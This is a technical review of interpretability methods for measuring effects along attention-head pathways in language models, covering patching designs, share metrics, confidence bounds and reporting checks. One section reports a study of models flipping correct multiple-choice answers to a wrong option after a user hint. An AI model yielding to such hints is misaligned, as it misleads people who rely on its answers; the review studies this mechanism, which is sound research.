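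| Group, in order | Where the heads act | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| D | At the earlier mention of the box number | Send the position of the right object to group C |
| C | At the box number in the final sentence | Attend to the earlier mention and send the position to group B |
| B | At the last token, in middle layers | Attend to the box number in the final sentence and send the position to group A |
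| A | At the last token, in later layers | Attend to the object and raise its logit |

They ranked heads by the relative change in the right object's log probability:

$$S = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{original}}}{\log p_{\text{original}}}$$

Log probabilities are negative, so a patch that makes the right answer less likely gets a positive score. The division gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model already gives the right answer a high probability. Lowering that probability from 0.99 to 0.90 produces a score of about 9.5, but lowering it from 0.50 to 0.25 produces a score of only 1. The ranking may therefore depend heavily on a few easy prompts.

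Tang and colleagues tested whether the signal carries an object's identity or its position. They made a second prompt with different objects in a different order, and copied its activations at the last token into the model's run on the original prompt. The model should then name an object from the second prompt if the activations carry identity, or the object at the copied position in the original prompt if they carry position. Patching the middle layers gave the result expected for position, both for objects in the initial list and for objects that an instruction had added.

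This is stronger evidence of transmission than a distance, because it shows what information arrives. But the patch replaced the entire residual stream at the last token, so it does not show that group B delivered the information. Finding the groups one after another also does not measure the effect of the whole route from D to A. Measuring that effect would require corrupting only the signal that passes through all four groups.

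Different heads can produce the same position signal. The circuit for listed objects and the circuit for added objects shared few heads in groups C and D. Yet when Tang and colleagues patched one group at a time from one circuit into the other, group D transferred best. They conclude that the two versions of group D perform the same function.

The order of the heads also doesn't match the order of events in the text. Using the activations at the last token, simple classifiers predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 0.9 accuracy. Other classifiers, trained to predict which box each object was in, stayed below 0.3. The model seems to look up the relevant objects at the end instead of updating the contents of the boxes after each instruction.

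### Blocking one head to find a neuron's route

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses a measure called "routed sufficiency" to separate the effect that passes through a head from the rest. The task is to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" (is) and "The keys to the cabinet" (are). The output measure $G$ is the average log probability of the verb that fits the first phrase minus that of the verb that fits the second.

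Call the first phrase the base $b$ and the second the source $s$. The sufficiency of a component $c$ is the effect of giving it its source activation while the model reads the base, as a fraction of the task effect:

$$\text{Suff}(c) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{c \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

A value of 1 means that changing the component has as much effect as changing the subject of the sentence. Routed sufficiency, as described earlier, is the part of a neuron's effect that disappears when a later head cannot respond. For a neuron $n$ and a head $h$ whose value link stays at its base activation, it is

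$$\text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n,\, h \text{ held}) = \frac{G^{n \leftarrow s,\; h \text{ held}} - G^{n \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

Suppose $G$ is 3.5 on the base and −3.5 on the source. Changing the neuron lowers $G$ from 3.5 to 2.8, so its sufficiency is 0.10. With the head held fixed, the same change lowers $G$ only to 3.36, so the sufficiency is 0.02. The routed sufficiency is the difference, 0.08, so 80% of the neuron's effect passes through the head.

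The result is a signed share of the task effect, so it measures a pathway effect and not just transmission. But the method holds only the value link fixed. If the neuron changes where the head attends, that part of its effect remains.

The routed effects through two heads also need not add up to the neuron's total effect. In the small linear network, A's routed effects are +2 through B and +3 through C, and adding them counts the path through both heads twice. If each head can compensate for the other, blocking either one alone may remove none of the effect, and the neuron would appear to use neither.

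The study used this measure to follow the language model Pythia-1b during training. The model's accuracy on the task was 99.0% after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end. Two heads carried most of the number information at first, but a different head had replaced them by the end. Some of the same neurons remained important throughout, so a list of important neurons would not have shown that their signal now passed through a different head.

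The circuit generally shrank, though not steadily. Passing the paper's 50% thresholds for both necessity and sufficiency took about 42 subject neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In the final model, 18 neurons and one head captured the main route.

### Injecting a signal and removing the next stage

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied a proposed chain of three groups of heads. The prompt contains patterns of arbitrary words, such as ABA or ABB, and the model must complete a new one. Abstraction heads represent the words as variables, induction heads infer the rule, and retrieval heads supply the right word.

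In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on ABA patterns was 17% with one example and 99% with ten. Copying the outputs of all three groups of heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy to 88%. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs raised it to 67%. Wessel takes the gap between 88% and 67% as evidence that the improvement depends on the earlier stages.

The gap of 21 percentage points is weak evidence for the chain. Both experiments fix the outputs of the retrieval heads, so patching the earlier heads cannot change those outputs. The gap must come from signals that bypass the retrieval heads. Similarly, with no examples, patching the retrieval heads alone gave 18% accuracy, and patching the induction heads as well gave 56%.

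A second experiment tested the last step more directly. Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads on prompts with ten examples, combined them into one vector, and added a scaled-up version of it to prompts with no examples. The experiment then set one group of later heads to zero:

| Condition | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, 7 induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
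| Vector added, 9 retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

The vector has its full effect only when the retrieval heads are working. This does not prove that its signal passes through them, because setting a head to zero removes everything the head does, including functions unrelated to the vector. Holding the retrieval heads at their values from a run without the vector, as in the syntactic study, would remove only their response to the vector.

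The seven induction heads were unnecessary for ABB and only partly necessary for ABA. Wessel concludes that the vector can replace their output. These heads can therefore matter in a normal run but not on a route that starts from an injected signal.

### Reader and writer heads behind answer biases

A blocked route may also carry signals from heads with no special role in the explanation. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report an example in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a hint toward a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". They call each change of answer a flip.

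Their account involves two kinds of heads. Reader heads attend mainly to the letter of the suggested option. Writer heads attend mostly elsewhere, but replacing their outputs with those from the prompt without the hint reverses many flips. In Gemma 2 2B, the readers are heads 13.2, 13.6 and 14.2, and the writers are 15.7, 16.4 and 17.3.

To test the route between them, Gupta and colleagues restored the readers in 76 prompts with flipped answers, first with the writers free to respond and then with the writers frozen at their values from the run with the hint. They did the same with three random heads from layers 13 to 18:

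| Restored heads | Flips reversed, writers free | Flips reversed, writers frozen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| Three random heads | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Freezing the writers reduced the readers' effect from 17 to 1, so a signal that affects the answer passes from the readers through the writers. But freezing them also removed most of the random heads' effect, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the path through the writers is not specific to the readers. Without the random comparison, the drop would have looked like strong evidence for a path specific to the readers.

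The test used only one random set of heads, so it gives a poor estimate of how much more effect the readers have than other heads. Some of the random heads may also have been too late in the model to signal through the writers. Counting flips also does not measure the size of an effect, because a patch that only just flips the answer counts fully, while one that almost flips it does not count at all.

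The evidence that a small set of heads matters is much more specific. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, restoring the top eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of flips, while restoring random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. But most of the heads labelled as readers in those models reversed almost no flips when restored one at a time, so Gupta and colleagues tested the route only in Gemma 2 2B.

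The "reader" label is also uncertain. On questions without a hint, the reader heads in two other models attended most to a given option's letter in 22% to 47% of cases when the model chose that option, but in only 4% when it chose the right answer instead. Attention to the letter may therefore be partly a result of the choice rather than a cause of it.

In a related experiment, some of the random comparisons accidentally included part of the route. Gupta and colleagues compared two training stages of the model Tulu 3 8B, one of which was more easily swayed by hints. Swapping attention patterns in six middle layers between the two versions transferred most of this difference. Some random sets of layers transferred 63% to 74% of it, but those sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer head. When the researchers excluded the middle, reader and writer layers, all 20 new random sets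 transferred less than 30%.

### Four attention links behind an edited state

The four-link route in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* carries the effect of an edit to the model's activations. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model follows a series of moves and writes down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The experimenters flip this bit in the activations, leave the written text unchanged, and test whether the model applies the next move to the edited state.

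The score is the share of answers that fit the edited state minus the share that fit the original one. The paper also tests steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, but the four-link experiment did not use them. The route is therefore evidence about the edited state, not steering in general.

The results differed between two sets of rules for the moves. Under one, masking a single link in layer 22 lowered the score from 0.595 to 0.035. Under the other, masking any single link removed at most 24% of the score, but masking four together removed an average of 68.7% across ten data samples. The experimenters chose the links using two of the samples, and the average for the other eight was nearly the same (68.4%).

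This route had a larger effect than nearly all random sets of four links. The paper also reports a stricter comparison in which every random set, like the route, had three links from the current state and one from the next move. The median random effect rose from 0.055 to 0.093, but the route's effect of 0.532 still ranked at the 99th percentile.

The experimenters then masked each link alone, and also left each one out of the set of four:

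| Link | Effect when masked alone | Loss of effect when left out of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, from the current state | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 23, from the current state | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| Layer 19, from the next move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, from the current state | 0.078 | 0.039 |

Masking the layer 23 link alone has the smallest effect of the four, but leaving it unmasked reduces the joint effect by almost half. Masking the other three links together removes only 0.274, less than the sum of their separate effects (0.403). Masking layer 23 as well removes another 0.258, nearly four times its separate effect. One explanation is that layers 22 and 23 can both deliver the hidden bit, so masking one has a limited effect until the other is masked too. The joint effect of all four links (0.532) is close to the sum of their separate effects (0.472) because these two differences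 partly cancel.

Masking similar links from the visible part of the state barely changed the score, so the effect is specific to the hidden bit. The paper also reports that restoring the masked signals returned the score to its original level in all ten samples. This check adds little evidence, because putting back exactly what the mask removed should recreate the original run.

The four links carry much of the edit's effect, but they do not form a chain of heads. Each link is the attention from one token to another in a given layer, and all four end at the position where the model predicts the next bit. Without the edit, the model still predicted about 88% of next bits correctly. If the links were masked in that test, as the paper's criteria imply, the model has another way to do the task when the state is unedited.

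### Testing whether a path is enough by itself

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tests whether a path is enough to produce the right answer, whereas masking a route shows what the model loses without it. The paths are sequences of whole layers, each including all its heads and its MLP, so the results do not identify any ordered heads.

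One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They look for the layers that must process the name before the model can answer. First, they find where this processing can stop by copying the name's activations from one layer into all later ones. In this example, the answer stays the same when the copied activations come from layer 9 or later.

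Next, they test a shorter sequence, such as layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives the initial embedding of the name, and layer 8 receives layer 4's output. In the layers they skip, the name's activations come from a prompt about Bill Gates, for which the right answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", the chosen layers are enough to produce that answer. The search starts from the embedding and takes the longest jump that preserves the answer, then repeats this from the new layer.

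In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed more than one layer, and the paths often skipped layers. Most facts also had at least one alternative path, which was usually longer and ended later in the model. A noising experiment could miss such paths because the model can use one when another is corrupted.

The test only checks whether the answer stays the same and does not measure how much a path contributes in a normal run. It also gives layers inputs that they would not normally receive. Hochman and colleagues describe the later paths as alternatives to the ones the model normally uses, but passing the test shows only that a path can produce the answer, not that the model relies on it.

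### The designs compared on one route

In the small linear network, we can compare these designs on a route with a known effect, the path through A, B and C, which contributes +2 to the task effect of 5.

| Design | Result in the small network | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the later head | 2 from A to B, 1 from B to C, with no sign | *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* |
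| Pair score | +2 for A and B, −1 for B and C | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Changing A with and without B held | +2 | *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*; Gupta and colleagues, for groups of heads |
| Corrupting all the links on the route together | 0 | *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, for links that do not form a chain |
| Keeping only this path clean | +2, which passes a test for a positive output | Hochman and colleagues, for layers |

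The distances cannot distinguish this path from one that works against the task. Corrupting all the links gives 0 because it also corrupts other paths that use those links. Keeping only one path clean gives the right value here, but a test that records only whether the output is positive would also pass the direct path (+9) and the path through A and C (+1), without showing how much each contributes.

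Blocking B gives the right answer because every route from A through B also passes through C. If B could also signal directly to the output, the result would include that route too. To measure only the paths from A that pass through both B and C, an experimenter could corrupt A four times: with neither head held, with B held, with C held, and with both held. Writing $E$ for the effect of corrupting A in each case, the paths through both heads contribute

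$$E_{\text{neither}} - E_{B} - E_{C} + E_{B,C} = -1 - (-3) - (-4) + (-4) = +2$$

This is exact in any linear network, and either B or C can be a group of heads. In a trained transformer, the result may also include interactions between the routes, and it depends on whether the held heads have their clean or corrupted values.

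## How should a pathway result be reported and checked?

A pathway score is hard to interpret without knowing exactly how the experimenter measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the patching methods of seven earlier studies. They list six choices that every such experiment involves, such as whether to change whole heads or single links, and no two of the seven studies made the same six choices. For a pathway, a reader needs at least the following:

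| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Paths | The named heads in order, and whether the signal may also pass through MLPs or other heads between them |
| Links | Whether the signal enters each head through its query, key or value |
| Token positions | Where each head acts |
| Everything else | Which components stay fixed, at which values, and which can respond |
| Prompts | How the corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones, and how many pairs there are |
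| Direction | Noising, denoising or both |
| Output measure | For example, the logit difference between two named answers |
| Sign convention | Whether a positive effect supports the task |

The test should also match the claim. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of links, but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. That test can show whether the heads are sufficient, but not whether the links between them are right.

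The corrupted prompt determines which information the experiment removes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 25-", which it completed with a number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting head 5.6 with random noise lowered this to 82.5%, but replacing the head's activation with one from a prompt containing a different number left it at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model detect that the earlier token is a number, and both prompts in the second experiment have a number there.

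The choice of output measure can change how large an effect looks. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference avoids this problem but is awkward when a task has several right answers. For such tasks, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

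### Opposite signs for the same finding

Two experiments in one paper can give opposite signs to heads that all support the task. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies how GPT-2 medium completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The output measure is the logit of "C", the right answer, minus the logit of "B".

The main experiment restored clean activations in a corrupted run. Restoring head 11.10 raised the logit difference, so the head got a positive score. The next experiment used path patching to find the heads that 11.10 depends on, but it put corrupted activations into a clean run instead. Heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 got negative scores because corrupting what they send to 11.10 lowered the logit difference. All five heads support the task, and their scores differ in sign because the two experiments patched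 in opposite directions.

Kim and colleagues explain the reversal in an appendix. However, the figure caption there describes replacing corrupted activations with clean ones, which is the opposite of what the text describes. If the caption is right, a negative score would mean that a head works against the task.

Reversing the sign of a noising score calculated as the patched output minus the clean output converts it to the convention used here. A denoising score calculated as the patched output minus the corrupted output already has the right sign.

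Readers also can't tell from a head's name whether it helps or hurts the model. Kim and colleagues call head 11.10 a suppression head because it lowers the logit of "B", but this helps the model, since "B" is wrong.

Whether a higher faithfulness score is better depends on the paper. Many papers use "faithfulness" for a score that rises as a circuit reproduces more of the model's behaviour, but *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines it as a distance from the model's behaviour, so lower is better and 0 is a perfect match.

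### Expressing an effect as a share

Researchers often divide an effect by the task effect to make results from different tasks comparable. The simplest version is the signed share:

$$\text{signed share}(p) = \frac{E(p)}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted})} \times 100\%$$

The proportion explained, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use to score a chosen set of paths, is instead

$$\text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{average unexplained effect}}{\text{average total effect}}\right) \times 100\%$$

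Both effects are average distances from the clean output, the first with only the chosen paths clean and the second with every path corrupted.

Some papers also limit the range of the score. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses the same kind of distance for a single prompt but sets any negative result to 0%. Others limit the signed share to between 0% and 100%. The table applies all four scores to the small linear network from the earlier sections, where the task effect is 5.

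| Paths kept clean | Output | Signed share | Proportion explained | Same, with a minimum of 0% | Signed share, cut off at 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input → output | 9 | 180% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Input → A → output | −4 | −80% | −80% | 0% | 0% |
| Input → A → B → C → output | 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The first two together | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A signed share exceeds 100% when other paths work against the task, and it is negative when the path itself works against the task. The proportion explained can't exceed 100%, because a distance is never negative. It falls below 0% when the chosen paths give an output further from the clean one than corrupting everything would. The two paths in the last row score 100% on every measure, even though they leave out the other three paths.

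Reported shares can be very large. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences whose beginnings suggest the wrong grammatical structure. Its circuits for two types of these sentences had faithfulness scores of 0.20 and 3.48. The paper describes the second as over 300% higher than the full model, but a value 3.48 times as large is 248% higher.

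Shares become unstable when the task effect is small. Suppose a path has an effect of 0.5 on each of three prompt pairs, whose task effects are 4, 1 and 0.1. The shares are 12.5%, 50% and 500%, which average 187.5%. Dividing the average path effect by the average task effect gives 29%. If the third task effect were −0.1 instead, the average of the shares would fall to −146%, but the ratio of the averages would rise only to 31%.

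*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, averages the shares of individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that shares for single prompts can be far above 100% or below 0%, so a few prompts can dominate such an average. The ratio of averages is more stable but still unreliable if the average task effect is close to zero.

The proportion of an effect that a hypothesis explains can also change because the total effect changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a hypothesis about induction heads on ordinary text and on passages where copying an earlier sequence helps. The unexplained effect was similar, at 0.244 on ordinary text and 0.219 on the selected passages, but the total effect was 0.432 and 0.907. The proportion explained was therefore 44% on ordinary text and 76% on the selected passages, mostly because the total effect doubled.

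They also warn about using a model's prediction loss as the output. If the model is usually right and confident, its predictions for an unrelated prompt have a very high loss on the original answer, so almost any hypothesis explains nearly 100% of the total effect. They suggest comparing with the loss from guessing all answers equally often.

Fixed cut-offs for shares can mislead too. Mechanistic Validity's online guide, *Do-Calculus Mediation (NDE / NIE)*, says that the effect mostly bypasses a component whose share is below 30%. Head C of the small network has a share of 0%, but three of the five paths pass through it. The guide also says that the effects through and around a component add up to the task effect. As the guide defines them, both effects start from the clean run, so they add up to the task effect only when there is no interaction.

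A share is therefore easier to judge when the report also gives the pathway's effect and the task effect in their original units. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* does part of this by listing GPT-2 small's unnormalised score on each task.

### Variation between prompts

A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of an average effect. The experimenter repeatedly draws prompt pairs at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. The middle 95% of these averages is a 95% confidence interval. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* used 500 resamples of 2,000 jets. If the reported result is the path's share of the task effect, each resample should keep a pair's path effect and task effect together.

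The interval applies only to prompts like those in the sample. The IOI prompts that Miller and colleagues describe come from 15 sentence templates filled with different names. A thousand such prompts give a precise average for these templates but little information about other sentences. Resampling whole templates instead of individual prompts would show how much the result depends on a few templates.

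A pathway's effect can also vary widely between prompts even when the confidence interval for its mean is narrow. In the earlier example, where the effect is +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the rest, the 95% interval from 1,000 prompts is about −0.19 to +0.19. A report should therefore include the spread of the effects, and ideally how often they are positive.

Examining individual prompts can explain why an effect changes sign. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a passage that mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". The model's induction mechanism worked as usual, predicting "Folk" after the second "Newport", but the text did not repeat, so corrupting part of the mechanism improved the prediction of "Jazz".

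The report should also give the positive and negative parts of a pathway's effect alongside the net effect, as Liu and colleagues do for their path totals. It should state how finely the experimenter divided the paths, and whether they separated positive and negative effects before or after averaging over prompts. It should also list each head's effect.

### Confidence bounds for adaptive testing

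An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the experimenter chose the number of prompts in advance. Researchers often look at the results after 100 prompts, add more if the answer is unclear, and stop when the result looks convincing. Each additional look increases the chance that random variation will mislead them.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes using confidence sequences instead. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. The experimenter can then stop at any time. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version after $n$ tests is

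$$\hat{\theta}_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

where $\hat{\theta}_n$ is the average so far and $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The allowed chances of error $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$ over all possible numbers of tests. After 2,000 tests the margin is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for the same kind of bound with a fixed number of tests.

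A second version is narrower when the scores vary little. In this version, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether each new score will be above or below a proposed average. If the proposed average is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method rules out every proposed average for which the gambler reaches $20.

Asiaee tested both versions on circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. After 2,000 tests, the betting method had a margin of about ±0.005. The 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% of the task effect. To establish that the true average was at least 90% for this circuit, the betting method needed 102 tests and the simpler method needed 1,875.

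Researchers may also want to concentrate their tests on prompts or interventions where an explanation seems to fail. This would bias an ordinary average, so Asiaee weights each result. If a type of intervention makes up 10% of the intended tests but 25% of those run, each of its results gets a weight of 0.4. This corrects the bias, but in Asiaee's main comparison, on a digit classifier, random sampling had the lowest median number of tests both for confirming a good explanation and for rejecting a poor one.

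Testing many candidates requires a further correction. The simplest is to divide the allowed chance of error by the number of candidates. For the 4,096 MLP routes through three heads of GPT-2 small, a total allowed chance of 5% becomes about 0.0012% per route.

The method must be changed to measure signed pathway effects, because it raises negative recovery scores to 0 and lowers scores above 1 to 1 before averaging. If a pathway has a share of +100% on half the prompts and −100% on the rest, its true average is 0%, but the method would give 50%. More tests would only narrow the interval around 50%. If the experimenter knows the largest possible effect in either direction, rescaling that full range to 0–1 would preserve the signs. Asiaee does this when comparing two explanations, where the difference in scores can be negative.

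### Checking that the patch changes the right thing

A programming error can produce plausible scores for the wrong intervention. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for switching off single heads. In GPT-2, each layer places its heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by a matrix called the output projection, which mixes them. Setting one head's section to zero before the projection removes that head. The faulty code set a section of the same size to zero after the projection, which removed part of every head's contribution.

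Huang compared the two versions on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The head scores from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

Huang's code includes tests that the corrected intervention changes only the chosen head's section and that removing it restores the original output. The same mistake would be at least as serious in path patching, which depends on separating one head's signal from the others. Several checks have known answers:

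- Replacing clean activations with themselves should leave the output unchanged.
- Corrupting every path should give the output of the corrupted prompt.
- Patching the link to one head should not change the inputs of other heads in the same layer.
- In a small network with known weights, the code should give the known path effects.

Huang also found that accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so a head could lower the model's confidence without changing many answers. It got none of the addition problems right, so its accuracy there could not fall. The log probability of the right answer could still change in both tasks.

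### Held-out prompts and matched random paths

Choosing the strongest of many paths tends to overstate its effect, because some paths score highly by chance. Choosing the path on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another corrects this.

Huang did this for single heads, using 100 examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to test them. On the new examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set:

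| Heads | Average effect | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads | 0.412 | |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 random sets of heads did as well as the chosen heads, but the evidence that the chosen heads are specific to copying is much weaker. The chosen heads' effect on copying was 0.139 larger than their effect on addition, but about 8% of random sets had at least as large a difference. In a larger repeat of the experiment, the difference was only 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. A comparison with random heads therefore does not replace a comparison with another task.

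Matched controls for a pathway take more computation than Huang's controls, which needed no extra runs because they averaged single-head scores that were already available. The small linear network shows that head scores do not determine the effect of a path, so the experimenter has to patch each random path separately.

A route through heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2 small has 1,331 matched control routes that share none of its heads, because each of the three layers has 11 other heads. The controls should also use the same kinds of links, token positions and rules about intermediate MLPs. If the result concerns a group of paths, each random group needs the same number of paths.

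Most randomly chosen heads have little effect on a given task, so even a weak pathway may beat most random pathways. A stricter comparison would use heads from the same layers with individual effects similar to those of the chosen heads. This would test whether the chosen pathway matters more than others through similarly important heads.

### Freezing the middle heads and patching both ways

Comparing the effect of patching head A with and without a later head B frozen, as in some of the studies above, estimates how much of the effect passes through B. The report should state whether B is frozen at its clean or corrupted value, and whether freezing random heads from the same layer removes a similar amount of the effect.

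The difference can have either sign. If the route through B hurts performance on the task, freezing B makes A look more helpful. A researcher who expects the effect to shrink might then reject a real pathway.

The report should also give the noising and denoising results separately, because their average would hide any interaction. The experimenter should patch the same paths in both cases. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring a circuit's heads in a corrupted run also lets clean signals leave through links outside the circuit, so patching whole heads would not isolate the pathway.

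### An example report

The table reports the path through A, B and C in the small linear network.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Path | Input → A → B → C → output, with no other components in between |
| Links and positions | Fixed weights at one position, with no separate queries, keys or values |
| Other paths | All clean when noising, all corrupted when denoising |
| Prompts | One pair: $x = 1$ (clean) and $x = 0$ (corrupted) |
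| Output measure and sign | $y$, with a positive effect raising the clean output |
| Task effect | 5 − 0 = +5 |
| Path effect | +2 by noising, +2 by denoising, no interaction |
| Signed share | 40% |
| Positive and negative parts | +2 and 0 for this path; +12 and −7 for all five paths |
| Head effects | A: −1, B: −1, C: 0 |
| Uncertainty | No sampling error, because the calculation is exact for this pair |
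| Code check | The output is 5 with no paths corrupted and 0 with all five corrupted |
| New prompt | At $x = 3$, the path effect is +6 out of a task effect of 15, again 40% |
| Middle head frozen | Corrupting A has an effect of −1, or −3 with B held at its clean value; the difference is +2 |
| Matched random paths | None available, because no other path uses three heads; the other four paths have effects of +9, −4, +1 and −3 |

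The conclusion could read: "On this pair of inputs, the path through A, B and C raises the output by 2, which is 40% of the task effect, although none of the three heads has a positive effect by itself."
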